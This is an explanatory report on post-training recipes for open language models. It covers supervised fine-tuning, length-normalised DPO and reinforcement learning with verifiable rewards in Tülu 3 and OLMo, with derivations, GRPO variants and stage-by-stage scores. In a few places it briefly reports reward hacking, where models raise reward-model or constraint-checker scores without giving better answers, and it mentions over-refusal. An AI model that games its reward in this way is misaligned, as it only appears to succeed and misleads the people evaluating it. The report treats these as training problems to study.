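# Combining preference optimisation with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards in fully open recipes

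## How open language models are trained after pretraining

Post-training is all the training that developers apply to a pretrained language model to make it useful and safe. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the 405-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 received the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

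After pretraining, the model goes through three more stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it is trained to imitate example answers. In the preference stage, it is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it generates its own answers, and a program called the verifier checks each one and sets the reward. Ai2 used this sequence for Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and published enough for outsiders to examine each stage.

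### One model, three kinds of data

The smallest Tülu 3 model starts from Llama 3.1 8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters. For its SFT stage, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) assembled 939,344 prompts with answers. They generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it, and otherwise had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a new one.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) quotes an example of such a demonstration from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. The solution gives the steps (half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72), then the final answer, 72. SFT raises the probability of each token of that solution, given the tokens before it.

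Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. When they trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final number, without the worked steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. They also found that as the model repeatedly imitated the same solutions, its accuracy on a single guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then dropped. This presumably hurts later reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one.

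An example about style from Lambert's book helps explain the preference stage. A user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across, and then recommends rest. Both contain sound advice, and no program could mark either as wrong. Labelling the warmer answer "chosen" and the blunter one "rejected" creates a preference pair.

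Lambert and colleagues made 271,409 such pairs for the 8B model, mostly by machine. For each prompt, they drew four models from a pool and had GPT-4o rate each model's answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and a random pick from the lower-scoring answers became the rejected one. Some pairs included an answer from the SFT model itself. They then trained the model with a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed copy of the SFT model.

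The verifiable-reward stage uses Natalia's problem again, but without its solution. According to the description of Ai2's *GSM8k Data*, each record holds the prompt, the correct answer and the name of the dataset, which determines the verifier. The model writes a solution, the verifier takes the last number in it, and the reward is 10 if that number is 72 and 0 otherwise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then makes rewarded answers more likely, while a KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from the answer probabilities it had when the stage began. The set has 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K, 7,500 from a harder collection named MATH, and 14,973 instructions with a constraint that code can test, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. It is about a ninth the size of the preference set, but the run took 65 hours on 8 GPUs, compared with 10 hours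 on the same number for DPO.

### What each signal can express

A demonstration can contain anything that a person or a stronger model can write, including refusals. About 111,000 of Tülu 3's SFT prompts involve safety or other requests that a model should decline, as well as harmless requests that look dangerous. But a demonstration doesn't include a worse answer to compare with the good one. Lambert points out that SFT adjusts the model token by token towards one response, whereas preference training works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid.

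Preferences can cover tone, helpfulness and when to refuse, as long as the judge's ratings reflect them. Tülu 3 used GPT-4o to rate responses on four qualities, and harmlessness was not one of them. A refusal could therefore win a comparison only to the extent that GPT-4o rated it as helpful, honest or faithful to the instruction.

Preference pairs are also noisy. Because the rejected answer in a Tülu 3 pair is drawn at random, the two answers may differ greatly in quality or only trivially. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took more precautions when collecting pairs to train a reward model, which learns from comparisons to score new answers. It had a judge model assess each pair four times with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. It also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, since judges tend to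 favour long ones. Even so, DeepSeek found that prolonged training on preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers, so it used those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage.

A verifier applies a much clearer standard, such as whether the final answer is 72, but it is not infallible. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the correct number by faulty reasoning, and a verifier that checks only the number accepts them. Extracting the answer from the text can also introduce errors. Lambert and colleagues found that a more tolerant method of extracting MATH answers could raise reported scores by up to 10 points.

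The larger limitation of verifiable rewards is that they don't cover everything a model needs to do well. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, with rewards only for correct answers and for following a required format. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For R1, DeepSeek addressed the language mixing by adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which a program can count, although this slightly reduced performance. Harm could not be counted in this way, so DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

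The distinction between the two kinds of signal has since become less clear. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) extended the reinforcement learning stage to code, where tests can serve as the verifier, and to general chat, where a language model has to act as judge.

### Open weights and open recipes

The developer of an open-weight model releases its final weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. A fully open recipe also includes the training data, the code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ai2's first *OLMo* (2024) contrasted this approach with earlier releases, most of which had offered only weights and the code to run them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) released the full training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints for the next generation.

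Tülu 3's post-training is fully public, but it starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not released. This matters for experiments with verifiable rewards because, as Ettinger and colleagues warn, even spurious rewards can appear to work as well as correct ones if benchmark questions have leaked into the base model's training text. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 start from Ai2's own base models, whose training data is public, so anyone can search it for such leaks.

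Checkpoints from the end of each training stage let researchers study the stages separately. If a finished model solves more maths problems than an earlier version and refuses fewer harmful requests, researchers cannot tell from the final weights alone which stage caused either change. With the checkpoints, they can run the same test on the model after each stage and compare the results. Ai2 released these checkpoints for Tülu 3 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Alibaba has not released the base model for Qwen 3 32B, its open-weight model, so researchers cannot compare later versions with the model's state before post-training.

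The difference in score between the DPO and RLVR checkpoints measures only what verifiable rewards add to a model that has already had preference training. Measuring what they would add without preference training, or before it, requires a new training run. Open data and code make that run possible, and it can start from the SFT checkpoint.

### From RLHF to Olmo 3

The three-stage recipe grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022, with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, followed by training a reward model on human comparisons and then reinforcement learning against that model. DPO, published in May 2023, removed the need for a separate reward model. It had little visible effect until that autumn, when the Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 teams found that it worked well at a lower learning rate, and it soon became routine in open models.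 Much of its appeal was that it needed less compute. When Lambert and colleagues later compared the methods for Tülu 3, reinforcement learning with PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, and the PPO models scored slightly lower on average.

*Tülu 3* gave RLVR its name in November 2024. Others had already trained models on checked maths answers, as the paper acknowledges, but *Tülu 3* extended the method to other tasks and made it the last stage of a general-purpose recipe. Walsh and colleagues adopted that recipe for OLMo 2. In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* gave verifiable rewards a much larger role, as the main source of a model's reasoning ability. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 with three branches from one base model: Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement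 learning directly to the base model. By 2026, Lambert writes, leading commercial models go through many rounds of training, but their developers have not published the full details.

### The recurring benchmarks

Six tests of capability recur in the evidence on these models.

- GSM8K has about 1,000 test problems in school arithmetic, each needing two to eight steps, and counts correct final numbers.
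- MATH consists of competition problems in algebra, calculus and other branches, also with a final answer to match.
- AIME is a much harder competition for school students in the United States, in which every answer is a number.
- IFEval measures how often a model obeys constraints that a program can test, such as a word count.
- IFBench applies the same idea to less familiar constraints: Qwen 3 32B scores 86.5 on IFEval and 37.3 on IFBench in Ettinger and colleagues' results.
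- AlpacaEval 2 has a judge model compare answers to everyday prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and corrects for length.

Only AlpacaEval 2 depends on a judge's preference. Tülu 3's verifiable prompts come from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH and from IFEval's list of constraint types. Improvement on these three benchmarks after RLVR shows that the training worked on the kind of task it targeted, but it is weaker evidence that the model became more capable in general.

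### Order and harmlessness

Ai2 trains on preferences first and then on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek added preference-based rewards to R1 only at the end, after long training on verifiable rewards, and R1-Zero learned to solve competition problems without an SFT or preference stage. It is therefore an open question whether there is a good reason for Ai2's order, and whether combining the two methods makes a model more capable than either would alone.

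The second question is whether the sequence reduces harmlessness, meaning the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. Fewer refusals are not always a loss, because models also over-refuse, rejecting harmless requests that look harmful. But Tülu 3's last stage trains on maths problems and constrained instructions, and does not reward the model for keeping the refusals it learned earlier. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its previous behaviour on those prompts, but affects its behaviour on others only indirectly. That may be enough, because Lambert, a core contributor to Tülu 3, reports that reinforcement learning on a narrow set of prompts tends to leave a model's general capabilities intact. Only safety tests on successive checkpoints can show whether the same holds for refusing disguised harmful requests.

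## What the training objectives imply about order

DPO and RLVR each optimise an objective that has an exact solution for an idealised model, one that can give any probability to any answer. Such a model ends up the same whichever stage comes first. Any reason to prefer Ai2's order must therefore come from how real training differs from this ideal. Real models learn from a limited number of samples and use the same weights for every prompt.

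### The preference loss

Take a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Two models give each answer a probability: the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from the start of the stage. The logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities, $\Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Call this log-ratio $\Delta_c$ for the chosen answer and $\Delta_r$ for the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined the loss as

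$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \Delta_c - \beta \Delta_r\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that developers set. The quantity inside the brackets, called the margin, starts at zero, where the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

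An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so length alone can create a margin. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02, both in a chosen answer of 300 tokens and in a rejected one of 100. The log-ratios are 6 and 2, and the loss has fallen even though the model treats the two texts exactly alike, token for token. Lambert and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised form for Tülu 3, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

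$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \frac{\Delta_c}{|y_c|} - \beta \frac{\Delta_r}{|y_r|}\right)$$

If the average log-ratio per token is 0.02 for the chosen answer and −0.06 for the rejected one, then at Tülu 3's $\beta$ of 5 the margin is 5 × (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.4, and the loss is −log σ(0.4), or about 0.51. This $\beta$ is much larger than the 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues used by default, mostly because Tülu 3 divides each answer's log-ratio by its length in tokens. For answers of 50 tokens, the two settings give the same margin.

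The margin also determines how much each pair influences the next update, because the pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−margin). This weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.40 in the example above. It would be 0.60 if the margin were the same size but favoured the rejected answer. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight and simply raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones, a model meant to summarise forum posts repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

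The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −0.02 and −0.10 would also give a margin of 0.4, so a model can reduce the loss while making both answers less likely. The probability taken from them then goes to texts outside the pair, and the loss does not control which ones.

### The verifiable-reward objective and its optimum

RLVR maximises the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference model:

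$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[v(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The KL term is the average log-ratio between the two models over answers generated by the model being trained. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Lambert and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, and used a $\beta$ of 0.05 for the final 8B model.

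The solution takes three steps, which Rafailov and colleagues set out for any reward. Start by defining a new distribution, the reference model reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{v(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then rewrite the objective in terms of it. For a given prompt it becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on the model in training. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$ itself.

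Because a verifier gives only two values, the optimum has a simple form. It is the reference model's distribution with the probability of every correct answer multiplied by $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, and all probabilities then rescaled to sum to 1. With Tülu 3's settings, $\alpha/\beta$ is 200 and the multiplier is about 10⁸⁷. As long as the reference model has some chance of a correct answer, the optimal model is almost always right.

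By the same ratio, the penalty is weak, since the reward for one correct answer offsets 200 nats of KL. Learning to answer correctly takes far less KL than that. If the reference model solves a problem a quarter of the time, moving all its probability onto correct answers produces a KL of log 4, about 1.4 nats. The penalty is then 0.07, while average reward rises by 7.5. Even for a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, the penalty is only 0.35.

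### Why the order cancels out in the ideal case

Two correct answers to the same problem have the same multiplier, so their odds relative to each other stay exactly as they were in the reference model. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) treat this as a defect because they want models that produce varied solutions. They point out that a correct but unusual solution stays as rare, relative to common ones, as it was before, and that lowering $\beta$ does not change this. For a recipe that begins with preferences, the same property protects what preference training achieved. If that training has made clear solutions four times as likely as terse ones, ideal RLVR keeps that ratio among correct solutions.

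DPO has a solution of the same form. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss by rearranging the formula for the optimum to give the reward in terms of the language model, then substituting that into the Bradley–Terry model, where the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. With unlimited preference pairs, DPO therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the judge's implied reward. Both stages multiply probabilities and rescale them, and the order of the multiplications doesn't affect the result.

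In a hypothetical example, a model after SFT is right 30% of the time and writes clear and terse answers equally often. The preference stage makes clear answers four times as likely as terse ones, and the verifiable-reward stage removes wrong answers.

| Answer | After SFT | Preferences first | Then verifier | Verifier first | Then preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clear | 15% | 24% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
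| Correct, terse | 15% | 6% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong, clear | 35% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong, terse | 35% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The equality is exact for the original DPO loss. It is only approximate for the length-normalised loss, because the factor for each answer also depends on the answer's length.

A more important limit is that RLVR preserves the odds only among correct answers, so the preferred trait can still become less common overall. Suppose a model gives clear correct answers 10% of the time, terse correct ones 20%, clear wrong ones 60% and terse wrong ones 10%. Clear answers make up 70% of the total before RLVR and 33% after it, because most of the clear answers were wrong. RLVR would remove a refusal in the same way if the prompt demanded three paragraphs and the refusal had one.

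Optimising the objective exactly would not change the model's behaviour on prompts outside the verifiable set, because the solution for each prompt is independent of the others. An idealised model could train on school maths indefinitely and keep every refusal it had learned. In a real network, the same weights produce both maths solutions and refusals, so an update made for one can alter the other. If RLVR erodes what the model learned from preference training about other prompts, these shared weights must be the cause. Imperfect optimisation can also disturb the relative odds of answers to the training prompts, and the KL penalty does little to restore them. For example, suppose a model drifted into always giving one correct answer that the ideal model would give only 1% of the time. Its objective would fall by only 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23, when a correct answer earns a reward of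 10.

All of this follows from the formulas. They don't determine how large the side effects are.

### How PPO and GRPO approach the optimum

No one can compute the ideal model directly, because there are too many possible answers. Reinforcement learning algorithms instead draw a few answers from the current model, score them, and make the better ones slightly more likely.

PPO uses a second network, the value network, to estimate the reward to expect at each point in an answer. A token's advantage measures how much better the outcome was than the estimate. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Since PPO makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, it also limits how far each update can shift these probabilities. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to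 the update once its probability is more than 1.2 times what it was when the model sampled it. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.8 times its original value.

Lambert and colleagues initialised the value network from a reward model trained on preference pairs, after finding that this gave better GSM8K and average scores than initialising it from the DPO model. Tülu 3's RLVR stage therefore uses preference data, even though the verifier alone determines which answers are correct. This is a practical reason to prepare the pairs before RLVR begins, but the model itself doesn't have to be trained on them first.

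GRPO needs no value network. Given the problem about Natalia's clips, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, say eight.
2. The verifier gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. Suppose two are correct.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, which leaves +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.
4. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.433, to get about +1.73 and −0.58.
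5. Every token in an answer takes that answer's value as its advantage. The model then updates with the same clipping as PPO, and the KL penalty enters the loss as a separate term.

If all eight answers are correct, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. The model then learns nothing from the group, because GRPO uses only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

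Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the general case. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With seven correct answers out of eight, these are about +0.38 and −2.65, so the one wrong answer gets by far the largest push. Mroueh also solved for the ideal result of repeating GRPO with a KL penalty. In that result, every correct answer again has the same multiplier, so the argument about relative odds holds for GRPO too, and the success rate settles above the reference model's. But dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward, so a correct answer worth 10 has the same effect as one worth 1, and Tülu 3's ratio of 200 no longer describes the strength of the penalty.

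### Later changes to GRPO

Two papers from March 2025 revised GRPO for long reasoning. In *DAPO*, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition maths. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a variant named Dr. GRPO.

Both papers changed how GRPO treats length. The original algorithm averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so each token in a long answer counts less. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token of a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as each token of a 1,000-token answer. Liu and colleagues argued that this teaches models to make their wrong answers longer, and that it may explain part of the growth in length that others had taken for deeper reasoning. They found the same division by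 length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO. Dr. GRPO removes this division, while DAPO uses a token-level loss, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group so that every token has equal weight.

Liu and colleagues also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, while DAPO kept the division. Dividing gives extra weight to questions on which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. It multiplies the advantages by about 3.0 in a group with one correct answer out of eight, and by 2 in a group with four.

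DAPO also changed clipping. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one batch, while a token at 90% has no effective limit, since 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. Unusual continuations therefore gain slowly, and the model's answers soon become nearly identical. DAPO raised the upper limit to 0.28. Because the limit applies afresh to each batch, the difference compounds, and a token can now go from 1% to 10% in about ten batches rather than thirteen. The team kept the lower limit at 0.2 because they expected a looser one to push some tokens' probabilities to zero.

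DAPO also discards groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with mixed groups. This filtering produced the largest single gain in the team's tests. Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024. Better handling of answers that exceeded the length limit, the higher clip and the token-level loss together raised the score to 42%, and filtering then raised it to 50%. The team added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

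### What dropping the KL penalty removes

Both papers also dropped the KL term, for different reasons. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Liu and colleagues reasoned that the penalty keeps a model close to the answers on which a learned reward model is reliable. A rule-based verifier is not limited to such a region, so they considered the penalty unnecessary, and removing it saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

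Neither argument covers the retention of learned preferences. Both teams trained directly from base models, which had not been through preference training. The claim about verifiers is also too strong for some tasks. Mroueh notes that the Tülu 3 team saw reward hacking on prompts with checkable constraints when the KL penalty was weak.

Without the penalty, the conclusion of the derivation above no longer follows. Every model that always answers correctly gets the maximum reward. In the invented example, a model that keeps the 80/20 split between clear and terse answers scores the same as one that is always terse. The objective does not favour either model, so the result depends on the path that training takes.

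Theorists disagree about where this training leads. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing of a model's answers to maximising average reward. On this account, the KL penalty only opposes the narrowing, and needs careful tuning to do so. By contrast, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved in *RL's Razor* that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and under certain conditions, training on the model's own answers converges to the always-correct model closest in KL to the starting model. This is the starting model restricted to its correct answers, so the 80/20 split returns without a KL penalty. Intuitively, each update only reweights answers the model already gives, so it should not pull towards a distant model.

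The proof assumes that the set of possible models is convex, meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set, but neural networks may not satisfy this. Shenfeld and colleagues still found the predicted pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, science questions and tool use, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while SFT runs that reached the same accuracy on the new task lost much more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to training on the model's own answers, not to the KL term.

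This is good evidence that a model can keep older abilities without the penalty. It is weaker evidence about preferences, since none of the six benchmarks tests refusals of harmful requests or uses a judge to rate style. Without the penalty, the objective no longer guarantees, even in the ideal case, that the effects of an earlier preference stage survive, so their survival depends on a tendency of the training procedure.

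### The case for preferences first

The arguments for either order are conjectures about how real training differs from the ideal, though some include one step supported by a derivation.

DPO takes little compute and is fairly stable because it needs no sampling during training. That is a good reason to include it, but not to put it first. A better argument for putting it first is that reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If the chance of a correct answer is $p$, a group of eight contains both correct and wrong answers with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$, and only these mixed groups provide a training signal. About 8% of groups are mixed at a success rate of 1%, compared with 57% at 10%. An earlier stage that raised the success rate on hard problems from 1% to 10% would therefore give each batch about seven times as many useful groups.

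This calculation doesn't require that stage to use preferences, since SFT can raise the success rate too. Verma (2026) advises getting SFT right first and then trying partial credit if rewards stay at zero, in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs. The case for DPO therefore depends on whether it adds something that SFT can't. Ettinger and colleagues write that the contrast between good and bad answers took Olmo 3 Think beyond what SFT alone could teach, and that it "primes the model for effective reinforcement learning". For the Instruct branch, they used preference pairs to encourage brevity and report that the model stayed brief through the later reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues saw a related effect on GSM8K, where runs from an SFT checkpoint and from a DPO checkpoint reached the same training reward,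 but the SFT run moved further from its starting point to get there.

Preference training could also give RLVR a worse starting point. Ideal RLVR doesn't change the relative odds of correct answers, so an approach that preference training has made rare among them stays rare. If judges favour short, polished solutions, the model may seldom produce the long, exploratory ones that help with hard problems. How often this happens is an empirical question.

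Preference pairs may also become outdated if reinforcement learning comes first. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model writes both answers in each pair. When the pairs come from elsewhere, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch. Lambert and colleagues also found that DPO worked better when some pairs included an answer from the SFT model about to be trained. After a long run of reinforcement learning, the model may no longer write anything like the answers in the old pairs, and making a rejected answer less likely has little effect on a model that would never have given it.

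The pairs become more stale the further the model moves. For Tülu 3 70B, the KL divergence stayed well below 1 throughout the run, probably because of a low learning rate, so the old pairs would have fitted the final model almost as well as they fitted the original. The objection is much stronger for a model like R1, which learns to reason at length.

The two methods may also differ in how much they disturb earlier training. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on science questions. For the same accuracy, the two that trained on the model's own answers, one with negative examples and one without, changed the model much less than the two that used fixed data. One of the fixed-data methods was SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from pairs of correct and incorrect answers. If DPO behaves similarly, a final DPO stage would be more likely to erode the gains from verifiable rewards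 than a final RLVR stage would be to erode learned preferences. This inference rests on one task and a small model, and DPO, unlike SimPO, measures changes against a reference model.

### The case for preferences last

Tülu 3 runs RLVR last, and the verifier does not score clarity, tone or refusals, so any damage that RLVR does to them through shared weights goes uncorrected. A final preference stage can repair that damage, and it also works on the answers that users will see, including the long reasoning that appears only after reinforcement learning.

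Developers can avoid reusing stale preference pairs by sampling new answers from the model after RLVR and having a judge compare them, though this requires generating and rating a new dataset. *Retaining by Doing* suggests refreshing the data during training as well, because fine-tuning on answers generated once from the initial model did not prevent forgetting, while generating new answers at every pass reduced it substantially. DeepSeek's method for R1 avoids staleness entirely, since a reward model can score any answer the current model writes.

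A preference reward only approximates what people want, so training can over-optimise it. Lambert argues that training on it therefore needs both regularisation and a strong starting point. The need for a strong starting point explains why SFT comes before preference training, and is compatible with putting RLVR before it too. The need for regularisation favours keeping a final preference stage short, as DeepSeek did.

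Developers could also avoid choosing an order by adding the two rewards in a single stage. In the ideal case this gives the same model as running the stages in sequence, because adding rewards multiplies the corresponding factors. In practice it adds the preference reward's noise to the maths training. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the verifier's on GSM8K, results were less consistent and maths scores lower than with the verifier alone.

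## Tülu 3 and OLMo 2: capability scores after each stage

Ai2 has published scores after every training stage for seven models: three sizes of Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1, and four sizes of OLMo 2, which applies nearly the same recipe to Ai2's own base models. In all seven, the preference stage raised the average capability score more than the verifiable-reward stage did. Most of the gain from verifiable rewards came on the three benchmarks that the training prompts resembled.

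### How Ai2 trained Tülu 3

Maths problems make up about 36% of Tülu 3's SFT prompts, and code another 15%. Lambert and colleagues first built a separate mixture for each skill to estimate how high its score could go. They then merged the mixtures and added or removed datasets where a skill lagged. Without the maths data, the 8B model's GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Without the synthetic prompts, which GPT-4o wrote from the viewpoint of invented people, the model's IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. SFT therefore teaches the skills that verifiable rewards later target. Training made two passes over this data for the 8B model, at a learning rate (which sets the size of each update) of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

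The preference stage made a single pass through 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B. Roughly 96,000 of the 8B pairs use prompts with an explicit constraint. For about 20,000 of those, GPT-4o relaxed one constraint in the prompt, and the team used an answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected answer to the original. Extra pairs aimed at maths and code slightly lowered the average score without improving maths or code scores, so the team left them out.

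Tülu 3 chose length-normalised DPO after a trial on an early SFT checkpoint with an average score of 55.7. Standard DPO brought the score to 55.2, SimPO to 52.9 at best, and PPO with a learned reward model to 55.5. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the checkpoint, scoring 57.3 after one pass through the data but 53.4 after three passes with otherwise identical settings. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the team tried six settings of length-normalised DPO and only one of standard DPO, but it shows that a preference stage can make a model worse if the settings are wrong. The final learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the 8B model and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the 70B.

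For the last stage, the 8B PPO run allowed for 100,000 rollouts, a little over three for each of the 29,946 prompts, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. A rollout that reached the length limit without finishing received a reward of −10. The 70B run allowed for 400,000 rollouts at a third of that learning rate. Its KL coefficient is uncertain because the paper gives 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another. The stronger penalty at 0.7, together with the low learning rate, might help explain why the model moved so little from its starting point. When Lambert and colleagues tried a higher learning rate, the KL divergence could rise sharply early in the run, and average scores fell.

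The training prompts also matched the tests in format. Each GSM8K training problem came with the same eight worked examples that the benchmark puts before every problem, and the MATH verifier extracted answers using the benchmark's rules. Some of the improvement on these two tests could therefore come from the model learning the expected format.

| Stage | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32 GPUs for 6 hours (192 GPU-hours) | 64 GPUs for 50 hours (3,200) |
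| DPO | 8 GPUs for 10 hours (80) | 64 GPUs for 19 hours (1,216) |
| RLVR | 8 GPUs for 65 hours (520) | 48 GPUs for 60 hours (2,880) |

Training the reward model for PPO's value network took another 72 GPU-hours. The DPO figures cover only training, not generating and rating the answers. Even so, reinforcement learning used by far the most compute of any stage for the 8B model.

### Tülu 3's scores

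The scores below come from Ai2's model card for *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*. Each cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Ai2's main averages include safety as one of the benchmarks, but the second row excludes it.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with safety | 60.4 → 64.4 → 64.8 | 72.6 → 75.9 → 76.0 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |
| Average without safety | 57.4 → 62.3 → 62.9 | 70.6 → 74.7 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 79.0 → 80.0 |
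| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |

The 405B averages cover fewer benchmarks, so they can't be compared with the other two columns. Elsewhere Lambert and colleagues give slightly different averages for the smaller models: 60.6, 64.7 and 65.1 at 8B, and 72.6, 76.2 and 76.2 at 70B. The two sets differ almost entirely in BigBenchHard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. At 70B, the preference stage lowers that score by 0.9 points in one set and raises it by 2.2 in the other, so the way a benchmark is scored can change the average more than the whole RLVR stage did.

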